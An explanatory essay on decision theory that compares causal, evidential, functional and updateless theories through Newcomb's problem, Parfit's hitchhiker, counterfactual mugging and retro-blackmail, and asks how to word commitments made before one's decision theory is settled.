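# Committing to a policy before knowing which decision theory you will hold

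## What decision theories disagree about, and what a commitment is

A decision theory is a rule that picks out the rational option for an agent with given beliefs and preferences. Philosophers disagree about which such rule is right, so a person who thinks about the question may hold one theory today and another in ten years. Most promises, such as a promise to repay a loan by Friday, mean the same thing on every theory. But a promise about *how one will decide* may require different things depending on which theory the promiser later adopts.

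One couple put such a promise into their wedding vows. *My Marriage Vows*, a post by one of them on the forum LessWrong, sets out a vow to follow, in everything, the policy that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects. This formula from bargaining theory splits the gains from cooperation so that each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The couple were to judge policies from the standpoint of the wedding day, before either knew how the marriage would go. In discussion with readers, the author described a case in which the policy would keep the two married after the marriage had turned out badly for one of them, because staying together had been the better plan for both in advance. The author then added a clause that if the couple came to believe in a different decision theory, they would follow that theory's closest analogue of the policy they had written in the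 terms of their original theory.

Nobody could know on the wedding day what that clause would require. Suppose the marriage turns out badly for one spouse. If that spouse has come to think that an act should be judged only by its future effects, leaving looks rational and the vow looks like an obstacle. A spouse who thinks that one should stick to whatever plan was best at the start sees no conflict between keeping the vow and acting rationally.

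### Causes, news and decision procedures

The theories all rank options by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values to the agent of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories disagree about which probability to use. It should be the probability of the outcome *if* the agent takes the option, but that "if" can be read in more than one way.

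Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. To compare acts, she imagines changing her act and whatever it would cause, while holding the rest of the world fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence. Under EDT, she should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it, whether or not the act causes the good outcomes that go with it.

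Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), on which the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and a good predictor of her choices to two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other, working correctly, still showed 7336.

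MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the three theories as variants of one formula. If E[U | …] stands for the utility to expect given whatever follows the bar, then in slightly simplified notation the agent maximises:

- EDT: E[U | act, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

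The "do" marks an intervention. The agent supposes that something from outside sets the act, so that the act carries no information about what came before it. In the FDT line the intervention falls on the rule that produces the act, and the observations have dropped out. Their absence makes FDT *updateless*: the agent follows the policy that was best by her earlier beliefs, even after learning which situation she is in. (A later variant, open-minded updatelessness, judges that earlier choice with possibilities and principles discovered since.)

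Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first stated such a rule. It is compatible with either a causal or an evidential view of choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the dispute between CDT and EDT and the dispute over updating as separate dimensions, which is the clearer way to think of them.

### Three problems

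In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

An EDT agent takes only box B, because this has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. A CDT agent reasons that box B is already either full or empty. If q is the probability that it is full, taking only box B has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 for any q. She therefore takes both, and usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor has usually predicted her choice. An FDT agent takes only box B,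 because when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, she imagines the prediction changing with it.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with an imaginary lesion that causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, in a world where smoking is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, so the EDT agent abstains. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because whether they have the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of their decision.

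Parfit's hitchhiker comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Reasons and Persons what is self* (2013), a blog post on the book, reproduces the passage. A man whose car has broken down in the desert offers a stranger a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay until they arrive, he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never denies himself anything. Paying once he is home would leave him worse off, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the stranger can tell.

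In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, cannot enforce payment there, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying would bring about nothing she wants. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she had paid would only tell her that she had lost $1,000. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. An FDT agent would pay in the city, so she can honestly say that she will, and she gets the lift.

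The calculation is different in the desert. Suppose the driver misjudges one in a hundred honest people and one in a hundred liars. Someone who will pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who will not pay faces an expected loss of $990,000.

The last problem is harder to accept. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a perfectly honest predictor called Omega who tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that it would have given her $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had no warning, and she will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, it is worth −$100.

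According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse and an updateless agent pays. The stipulation that Omega never returns matters because in a repeated game even a CDT agent would apparently have reason to pay now for the sake of later rounds. FDT's verdict follows from the formula above, which does not include observations such as how the coin landed.

| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
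|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | keeps the $1,000 | refuses |
| EDT | takes one box | keeps the $1,000 | refuses |
| FDT | takes one box | pays | pays |
| Updateless choice | takes one box | pays | pays |

The bottom row takes "earlier beliefs" to mean beliefs from before the prediction, the ride or the toss.

### Acts, policies and plans that go sour

An act belongs to one situation. A policy assigns an act to every situation that the agent might face, so an agent with two possible situations and two acts in each has four policies to compare, and one with ten such situations has 1,024. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes how an agent might choose among them. Before receiving any input, she considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

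EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the weight she gives to history E on the supposition that she implements f, and U(E) is its value to her. She keeps the mapping with the highest total. When an input arrives she looks up the act that the mapping assigns to it and performs that act, without any fresh calculation.

Choosing a policy usually gives the same answer as choosing the best act in each situation as it comes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the theories agree in simple settings, where the only events correlated with an agent's act are those the act causes. The answers differ when something in the world responds to the policy itself. The driver in the desert decides whether to stop based on what the agent *would* do in the city. An agent who waits until she is in the city to compare paying $1,000 with paying nothing leaves the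 driver's decision out of the comparison.

The result is a plan that looks best beforehand and worst when the time comes to carry it out. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* defines it as a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. In the wiki's example, a drinker decides on Tuesday that if he buys whisky on Wednesday, he should not drink it until the weekend. On Wednesday he buys it and drinks it at once.

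The whisky case is a poor guide to the hitchhiker, though, because the drinker's choice can be blamed on a passing temptation. The hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as she did in the desert, and she has made no mistake about the facts. But she now knows that she is safe, and a CDT or EDT agent considers only the outcomes that are still possible given what she knows. *Updateless Decision Theory* makes the same point about counterfactual mugging, where CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega's request when it comes but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

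In the marriage vow, the earlier and later selves could also disagree because they use different rules for making choices. This could happen even if they had exactly the same preferences and information, since the later self might have adopted a new rule for turning these into a choice.

### What people mean by commitment

A commitment is a step taken now that makes a later act or policy binding, or more likely to be carried out. Decision theorists use the word for at least three kinds of step, which work quite differently.

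An agent can physically remove an option. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The hitchhiker could do something similar if, while still in the desert, she could send her bank an irrevocable order to pay the driver on arrival. She would then have nothing to decide in the city, so it would not matter which decision theory she held by then. CDT and EDT agents would both welcome the chance, though a CDT agent has less use for such devices once the prediction has been made. Philosophers disagree about how much it should count against a theory that its followers need such devices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disastrous sequences of choices, but held that this did not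 count against the theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that it should count against the theory.

Attaching a penalty to an option makes it more expensive without removing it. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega $100, so refusing costs $900 more than paying. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all take the loss into account because it is an ordinary effect of refusing. But the penalty has to be larger than what the agent would gain by backing out, which in the hitchhiker's case means more than $1,000. The agent also has to anticipate the problem, and Nesov designed his case so that she can't.

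A resolution or a promise leaves an agent's options unchanged and does not by itself change their payoffs. Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* analyses a promise to do something as expressing a resolution to do it, and the resolution as committing one to doing it, all else being equal. This is the easiest form of commitment to make. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to watch a single episode of a television series in a coffee break and then wants another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she sticks to the plan without any burdensome device to hold her to it. This form of commitment is also the most vulnerable to a change of decision theory. When a CDT agent who resolved in the desert to pay reaches the cash machine, her resolution has not changed any of the effects of paying. Whether it still gives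 her a reason to pay depends on what she now counts as a reason.

Real commitments often combine several kinds of commitment. A wedding vow is a promise, but it comes with witnesses whose opinion matters to the couple, and usually with a legal contract that makes leaving slow and expensive.

An updateless agent may not need commitments, because she already does whatever she would earlier have bound herself to do, even if she never considered binding herself. But this is true only while she stays updateless, and a person whose views about rational choice are still changing cannot assume she will stay updateless.

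## Whether to commit before the theory is settled

Someone whose views about rational choice are still changing may miss opportunities if she waits to settle on a theory before making promises, because other people act in the meantime. The driver in the desert, for example, will decide whether to give her a ride long before she has settled on one. Whether she should commit early depends partly on what she is unsure about.

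### Three kinds of uncertainty

Someone deciding whether to commit may not know which decision theory is correct. This is a question about rationality, and she can only answer it by weighing arguments. She may also not know which theory she will come to accept. To predict that, she can use some evidence that has no bearing on which theory is correct, such as how often she has changed her mind before or who her colleagues will be. Finally, she may not know what a theory that nobody has yet formulated would tell her to do.

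The theory she thinks is correct may not be the one she expects to hold later. Suppose she is 70% confident in CDT and is about to join a research group in which nearly everyone accepts EDT. She might reasonably think she is 80% likely to accept EDT in ten years. If she expects the group to win her over through social pressure, she has no reason to change her present view, but if she expects to meet good arguments there, she should already be less than 70% confident in CDT.

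Sometimes an agent's forecast of which decision theory she will hold is enough to determine how much a commitment is worth. Suppose she will face Newcomb's problem next year, and the predictor will study her shortly beforehand and predict her choice with 99% accuracy. She intends to take only box B, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will have switched to causal decision theory by then and will take both boxes. If she binds herself now to take only box B, she can expect $990,000. If she doesn't, she can expect 0.8 × $990,000 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $794,200. The commitment is therefore worth $195,800 to her.

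This calculation doesn't depend on which theory she thinks is correct. The predictor has not made the prediction yet, so binding herself would help cause the box to be full, and CDT, EDT and FDT agents all count that as a benefit. She only has to estimate how likely she is to change her mind. Which theory is correct becomes relevant again when the theories disagree about whether binding is worthwhile.

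A theory that nobody has formulated yet is harder to plan for. In 2005, someone might have divided her confidence between CDT and EDT and left nothing for the updateless rule that Dai set out in 2009. She could have reserved 10% for "some theory I haven't heard of", but she couldn't have worked out what that theory required. If she doesn't know what a theory recommends, her confidence in it can't help her choose between commitments, except by giving her a reason to prefer ones she can revise.

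### What agents gain by binding themselves

A CDT agent values binding itself when doing so will have good effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a software agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself once before the copying and once afterwards.

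If a CDT agent changes itself before it is copied, the copy will have the same change. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. Otherwise both will defect and it will get 1, so it rewrites itself. After the copying, nothing it does to itself will affect the copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. A CDT agent that missed its first chance to rewrite itself will therefore decline the second, even though its preferences are the same on both occasions.

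Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent free to rewrite itself at time t would adopt a rule often called Son-of-CDT, which is to always do what would have been best by the causal expectations it had at time t. An agent that follows this rule does well against any prediction that its rewriting could still influence, and no better than a CDT agent against the rest, which can include predictions made after the rewriting. For example, if someone copied the agent's code yesterday and uses that copy to make a prediction tomorrow, rewriting the agent today will not affect the prediction.

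An EDT agent has reason to bind itself in more cases than a CDT agent does. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent but the lights are off. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the money. A CDT agent has no reason to bind itself at this point, but an EDT agent does, because binding itself to take only box B would be evidence that the money is there. Once the lights are on and it can see the money, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so it would rather take both. A CDT agent therefore has to bind itself before the prediction, while an EDT agent can wait until just before it learns the result.

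EDT agents also need protection from a kind of trap that does not catch CDT agents. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal will happen. The researcher sends a message asking the agent for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one.

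An agent that would pay the researcher has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse hears from the researcher only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would pay a great deal to make sure it refuses.

An FDT agent would refuse without binding herself, and needs commitments only as protection against a change of theory.

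### Retro-blackmail

One might hope that the choice of theory doesn't matter much at the start, because a capable agent will notice where its theory serves it badly and repair it. Soares and Fallenstein designed a case they call retro-blackmail to show that a CDT agent would refuse one of the most useful repairs. A rich AI agent and a researcher known for honesty go through these steps:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
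2. The agent, which knows the situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse any demand for money.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent would take that chance, and whether it would end up paying.
4. If confident that the agent will pay, the researcher releases a computer virus and demands $100 million to deactivate it. Otherwise the researcher does nothing.
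5. The agent either pays, or refuses and lets the virus do $150 million of damage to each of them.

The agent's losses are as follows.

| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves itself alone, and would pay | $100 million | $0 |
| Agent rewrites itself, and would refuse | $150 million | $0 |

The researcher is examining the original code, which no rewriting can now change, so a CDT agent treats the probability of the virus as a fixed number, q. Its expected loss is q × $100 million if it leaves itself alone and q × $150 million if it rewrites itself. As far as the agent can see, the extra q × $50 million brings no benefit, so it leaves itself alone. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money.

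Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent might pay to avoid the repair. If the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to give in, q is 1. Paying $49 million to stay as it is and then $100 million to the researcher costs $149 million, less than the $150 million it would lose by refusing.

The agent goes wrong by treating all four cells of the table as possible. If the researcher predicts accurately, the agent faces the virus if and only if it doesn't rewrite itself, so its choice is between losing nothing and losing $100 million. An FDT agent recognizes this, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

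Acting earlier would not help the CDT agent either. In ordinary blackmail, where the researcher reads the agent's current code, an agent that had already rewritten itself would be safe, so a CDT agent would pay to rewrite itself. But the retro-blackmailer reads the code the agent started with. Nothing the agent does will affect that code, so a CDT agent would refuse to rewrite itself even years before the theft.

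A defender of CDT can answer that the researcher is rewarding agents for being irrational. If a billionaire paid people to choose whichever option came first in the alphabet, a CDT agent would have reason to become someone who chooses alphabetically, and nobody would conclude that this was the rational way to choose. That seems a fair defence of CDT as an account of rationality, but it is less help to someone deciding when to commit. Suppose she accepts FDT now and thinks she may accept CDT later. She has the protection if she binds herself today, but if she waits until she is a CDT agent, she will see only disadvantages in making the same commitment.

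People have no source code to steal, but others do judge them on old evidence. A man may have decided last year whether his fiancée would stay with him through a bad illness. Her vow today can't affect that past judgment, so if she follows CDT, she won't count improving it as a reason to make the vow. If he is still deciding and will listen to the vow, it could influence him, so even a CDT agent has a reason to make it.

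### Theories that recommend their own replacement

A person could change her decision theory even if she never expected anybody to predict her choices and so had little reason to care about Newcomb's problem. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give the worst outcome of a gamble, and about what to do when one's beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests such theories by applying each to the choice of a decision theory. He imagines someone who knows that she will face a choice between two options, each with a payoff between 0 and 1 in each of two possible states of the world. She doesn't yet know the payoffs, but she has to pick a decision theory now and use it when the choice comes. A theory is *self-recommending* if, by its own standards, she may pick it, and *self-undermining* if she may not.

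Expected utility theory passes the test because it selects the option with the highest expected utility in every choice an agent might face, so no other theory can have a higher average expected utility across those choices. Pettigrew proves this for the version in which the options have no bearing on which state obtains. He leaves causal and evidential decision theory, which drop that assumption, for future work.

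Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory fails for every risk attitude that Pettigrew tried except neutrality. Under her theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth its worse payoff plus R(p) times the difference between the payoffs, where p is the probability of the better payoff and R represents the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious agent with R(p) = p² can have either 1 unit for certain or a coin toss that pays 3 units or nothing. She values the toss at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she takes the certain unit. An expected utility maximiser values the toss at 1.5 and accepts it.

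Pettigrew then asked which exponent such an agent would choose for making her future decisions. With one set of beliefs, and all the possible payoffs equally likely, an agent with exponent 2 judged that she would do better with an exponent between 1.2 and 2, which would make her somewhat less cautious. An agent with exponent 0.5, who is fond of risk, also preferred less extreme attitudes, including neutrality. Pettigrew does not claim to show that every non-neutral risk function fails.

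The other theories apply to people who can't assign exact probabilities to their beliefs, or who have no probabilities at all. Someone might think the chance of rain is between 20% and 60% and be unable to say more. Each option's expected utility then depends on which probability in that range is used, and there are several proposals for choosing among the options.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Self-recommending? |
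|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | maximises expected utility using the middle of the range | yes |
| Γ-Maximin | picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest | no, for some ranges |
| Global Dominance | rejects an option if another's lowest expected utility beats its highest | no, for some ranges |
| Maximality | rejects an option if one alternative is better on every probability in the range | no, for the ranges tested |
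| E-Admissibility | rejects an option if every probability in the range favours some alternative | no, for the ranges tested |
| Maximin | ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case | yes |

Pettigrew argues that failing the test rules a theory out, because it can hardly be irrational to use a correct theory. But passing does little to show that a theory is correct. A rule that permitted everything would pass. Maximin also passes, because the agent might face a choice in which both options yield 0, so every theory has the same worst case.

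His argument is persuasive for the cases he considers, where the payoff depends only on the options an agent picks. It would be less persuasive in Newcomb's problem, because defenders of CDT hold that using the wrong theory can make people richer.

The result means that a commitment can run into trouble in ordinary life, even when no one has predicted anything and the odds have not changed. Suppose a couple promise each other to take only sensible risks with their savings. While both share the cautious agent's attitude, the promise forbids the coin toss. If one of them later becomes an expected utility maximiser, the toss looks sensible to that person and the promise seems to allow it.

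### Weighing theories that disagree

Sometimes the theories that a person takes seriously give opposite advice about a commitment. She could go with the theory she finds most likely, a policy that philosophers call My Favourite Theory. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes instead that rational choice should take her uncertainty about decision theory into account. One way to do this is to work out the value of an option under each theory, multiply it by her confidence in that theory, and add up the results. For someone divided between EDT and CDT, the value of an act A is

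P(EDT) × (expected value of A under EDT) + P(CDT) × (expected value of A under CDT).

The same calculation applies to a commitment. In the retro-blackmail case, an agent might be unsure whether to reason as an FDT agent or as a CDT agent. Under FDT, rewriting itself saves $100 million. Under CDT, if the agent is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, rewriting itself costs $50 million. If p is its confidence in FDT, it should rewrite itself when p × 100 is greater than (1 − p) × 50, that is, when p is more than one third. So it could have reason to bind itself even if it thinks CDT is more likely to be right.

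MacAskill supports the approach with two cases, which *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, repeats with small changes. In the first, the agent can take just an opaque box, which holds a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor expected her to take it alone, or take both the box and a stick of gum. Most people would leave the gum. In the second, the gum and the cure change roles. Taking both boxes gets her an extra million doses for certain, while EDT favours taking one box by only the value of a stick of gum. Here taking both seems right. Neither CDT nor EDT alone gives both answers, but weighing the stakes under each theory does.

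One could still insist that she should just do what the correct theory says, whichever that is. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a story about a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and she is about to make a choice on which lives depend. Under either theory she would do better to skip the book, then take both boxes if CDT is correct or one box if EDT is. So if she should just do what the correct theory says, she shouldn't buy the book, even though skipping it seems reckless. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) also argue against My Favourite Theory, as part of a broader defence of weighing theories when one is uncertain what one ought to do.

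### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues use the weighing method to argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT says, even if she is nearly certain that CDT is correct. Their main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99%-accurate predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

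Under EDT, taking only box B has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves one more life than taking only B.

Suppose she has 1% confidence in EDT and 99% in CDT. Weighted by her confidence, the advantage of taking one box is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and the advantage of taking both is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, so she should take both. To reverse this, the stakes under EDT would have to exceed 99 lives, 11.25 times the 8.8 lives here.

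In the wager, the missing lives come from other people's choices. In a large universe, or over a long future, many people who think somewhat as she does will face similar choices. Under EDT, her taking one box counts as evidence that they will too. Suppose it raises the probability by one percentage point for each of them. Each person then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. She needs another 99 − 8.8 = 90.2 lives, so taking one box comes out ahead if there are more than 90.2 ÷ 0.088 = 1,025 such people. Under CDT, the stakes stay at one life however many there are, because she has no effect on what they do. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a modest number, given an estimate that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

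They say the argument works for FDT too, since an FDT agent takes some non-causal connections between choosers into account. An altruist who accepted FDT would therefore have a reason to bind herself even against predictions that her binding can't affect.

There are several ways to resist the argument. It assumes altruism, since someone who cares only about her own box gains nothing from the cures that strangers find. It also assumes that people who choose as she does outnumber people who tend to do the opposite. And if the universe is infinite, then on the method MacAskill and colleagues use to compare infinite worlds, any confidence in EDT above zero is enough, so even someone 99.9999% sure of CDT would have to act against it. An awkward implication of this method is that moving the same people to different places can change which world is better.

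MacAskill and colleagues regard it as an open question whether one should weigh theories in this way. MacAskill's earlier paper used uncertainty about decision theory to argue for the causal approach instead. The method's result clearly depends on which cases one considers, and the wager seems too fragile to support a lifelong promise by itself.

### Comparing the stakes

All of these sums assume that a life or a dollar counts for the same amount under each theory. The matching assumption in moral philosophy is notoriously hard to defend. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory includes a way to convert amounts of happiness into amounts of virtue, so it is unclear what it would mean for more to be at stake under one theory than under the other.

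MacAskill and colleagues think that decision theories avoid the difficulty. EDT and CDT differ only over probabilities. The values come from the agent, who doesn't start caring more about lives when she changes her decision theory, so one can use the same values under both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues show that EDT doesn't always have the higher stakes on this scale, in reply to a possible objection that the scale is rigged in its favor. In their example, box A contains $10,000 for a good charity, and box B contains $20,000 or nothing. The agent has an evil twin who makes the same choice as she does, but with half as much money, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Under CDT, $10,000 is still at stake. Under EDT, the twin's gifts cancel half of hers, so the stakes fall from $9,600 without the twin to $4,800 with him.

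The theories of risk discussed above need a different method, because they disagree about more than probabilities. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, assumes that all reasonable theories agree about outcomes that involve no risk. Under each theory, a given gamble is as good as some certain outcome, so these certain outcomes can serve as a common measure. For the coin toss between 3 units and nothing, the certain equivalent is 1.5 units under expected utility theory and 0.75 for the cautious agent. Compared with 1 unit for certain, the toss is therefore 0.5 better under expected utility theory and 0.25 worse for the cautious agent, so someone equally confident in both views should take it.

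Some theories don't supply even this much. Maximality gives an agent a list of permissible options but no measure of how much better one is than another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses a similar problem for moral theories that only rank options. Inventing numbers for such a theory would misrepresent it, while ignoring the numbers in other theories would throw away information. The paper proposes describing these theories with ranges of numbers. It concedes that if a theory contains only a ranking, this method will usually rule out only options that are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, but adds that few credible theories contain so little. A theory that ranks giving $4,999 to charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, should also be able to represent the bombing as *much* worse.

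If a decision theory has not been formulated, an agent has nothing to measure on any scale, so any figure she used for it would be a guess.

### The regress

A deeper problem with weighing is that if she is unsure which decision theory is correct, she should presumably also be unsure how to weigh the theories. She then needs a rule for weighing the weighing rules, and she may doubt that rule too. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this regress is a serious challenge. They can't stop it by being certain that some form of weighing is right, because My Favourite Theory, which involves no weighing, deserves at least a little confidence. They assume for the sake of argument that a solution exists.

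Harris calls his reply "when forced, do your best". He thinks all decisions are forced, because at any moment one must either decide or keep deliberating, and deliberating takes time that may be valuable. So an agent has to act on the best judgment she can reach, even if she still has higher-level doubts. This is a sensible answer to someone who says she can't commit until she has settled every question about rationality, but it doesn't show that her best judgment is right.

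The regress also affects what she should promise. Suppose she promises always to do whatever scores highest when she weighs the theories by her confidence in them. In five years she may think this was a bad way to weigh them, and then she won't know whether to apply the old method or the new one. She can avoid this particular problem by doing the weighing now and promising to follow the policy that results. Her later views about weighing would then not change what she had promised, though they might well make her regret it.

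She can ignore the regress if every theory she takes seriously favours the same commitment, because any reasonable way of weighing them will favour it too.

### Committing now, waiting, or committing narrowly

The strongest reason to commit now is that a commitment made later is often worth less. A CDT agent gains nothing by binding herself once she can no longer influence the relevant prediction, and an EDT agent gains nothing once she has learned how things turned out. Someone who may later convert to either theory therefore has limited time to protect herself. She can also face pressure to commit before other people do.

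An agent who waits may learn which theory is correct. The example of the $5 book shows how valuable that could be. If we ignore the other people in the universe, the agent with 1% confidence in EDT who must choose between the boxes of medicine takes both boxes without the book. With it, she has a 1% chance of discovering that EDT is correct, taking one box, and saving 8.8 more lives in expectation. The book is therefore worth 0.088 lives, at a price of about $57 per life saved. If she were equally confident in both theories, she would take one box without the book, and reading it would have a 50% chance of leading her to save one more life, so it would be worth half a life.

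Ordinary reflection isn't as good as the book, which gives her the truth before she has to choose. Ten years of reading and conversation will give her a new opinion, which is worth waiting for only to the extent that her changes of mind tend to be improvements. What she learns must also affect what she does. Harris points out that someone could discover that the correct decision theory rates all her options lower than she had, without changing which of them is best. If she would make the same promise whatever she concluded, she has no reason to delay it.

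She can often get most of the benefit of both by committing only in cases where every theory she takes seriously favours binding herself now, and where she might otherwise fail to act accordingly later. Parfit's hitchhiker is the obvious example. Counterfactual mugging also qualifies if she can bind herself before Omega makes its prediction and tosses the coin, because at that point being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on every theory. Retro-blackmail doesn't qualify, because a CDT agent would reject the commitment at any time, so she could justify it only by weighing the theories against each other.

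The couple in the marriage vow promised to follow their policy in everything. They could have promised only to stay together through the kinds of misfortune that both had accepted in advance as a fair risk. This narrower vow would have protected them against the change of mind that worried them most, while leaving their decisions about money, work and children open to whatever they later learned about making decisions. There would also have been less in it to conflict with whatever theory they later held. But a narrow vow protects only against the dangers they had thought of, and someone who expects to convert to CDT before she has thought of the others may be right to promise more.

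## Wording a commitment that refers to a later theory

The couple in the marriage vow wrote down a policy and planned to use any later decision theory only to find the policy's closest analogue. A promise can instead rely on the later theory for everything, or not mention it. Even a small change in wording can remove all of a promise's value.

### Three wordings

Suppose someone binds herself at time 0, and the commitment falls due years later in some situation s. By then she holds a decision theory T, which may not be the one she started with. She could have worded the commitment in any of these ways:

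- Fixed: "I will do π(s)", where π is a policy she wrote out at time 0.
- Deferring: "I will do T(s)", where T(s) is the act that T recommends in s, given what she believes when she gets there.
- Retrospective: "I will do π_T(s)", where π_T is the policy that T says she should have bound herself to at time 0, given what she believed at time 0.

Under the deferring wording, she applies T to the choice in front of her. Under the retrospective wording, she applies T to a choice she can no longer make, which is what to bind herself to at time 0. In symbols,

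π_T = the policy π that maximises V_T(binding oneself to π at time 0),

where V_T is expected value as T calculates it from her beliefs at time 0. If T is CDT, V_T counts the effects that binding herself would have had. If T is EDT, V_T is the value she should have expected on learning that she had bound herself. (The couple's own wording, a translated commitment, starts from a written policy and looks for its equivalent under T.)

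The hitchhiker in the desert makes a fixed commitment if she tells the driver "I will pay you $1,000". She makes a deferring commitment if she says "In the city I will do whatever I then think is rational", and a retrospective one if she says "In the city I will do whatever I then think I should have bound myself to do out here". If she is a CDT agent when she reaches the cash machine, she keeps the money under the deferring wording. She pays under the retrospective wording, because binding herself to pay while in the desert would have got her the lift.

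Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why the retrospective wording has to mention her earlier beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT or EDT agent would take both boxes if she waited until she saw the money, but given the chance beforehand, she would bind herself to take only box B if she found it full. With a 99%-accurate predictor, she could then expect $990,010. To act as she would ideally have bound herself to act, she has to choose a decision rule instead of an act and ignore what she has observed. If she compares rules while taking into account that box B is full, she will still prefer a rule that takes both boxes, since the million is there whichever rule she picks. A promise to do "what I should have bound myself to, given what I know now" would therefore fail here.

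### Why a deferring commitment adds nothing

An agent who has made a deferring commitment will do T(s) when she reaches s, and so will an agent who has made no commitment and acts on T. They behave alike in every situation, so a predictor who cares only about what they will do has no reason to treat them differently. The commitment therefore gains the agent nothing, and she loses any time or resources she spent making it.

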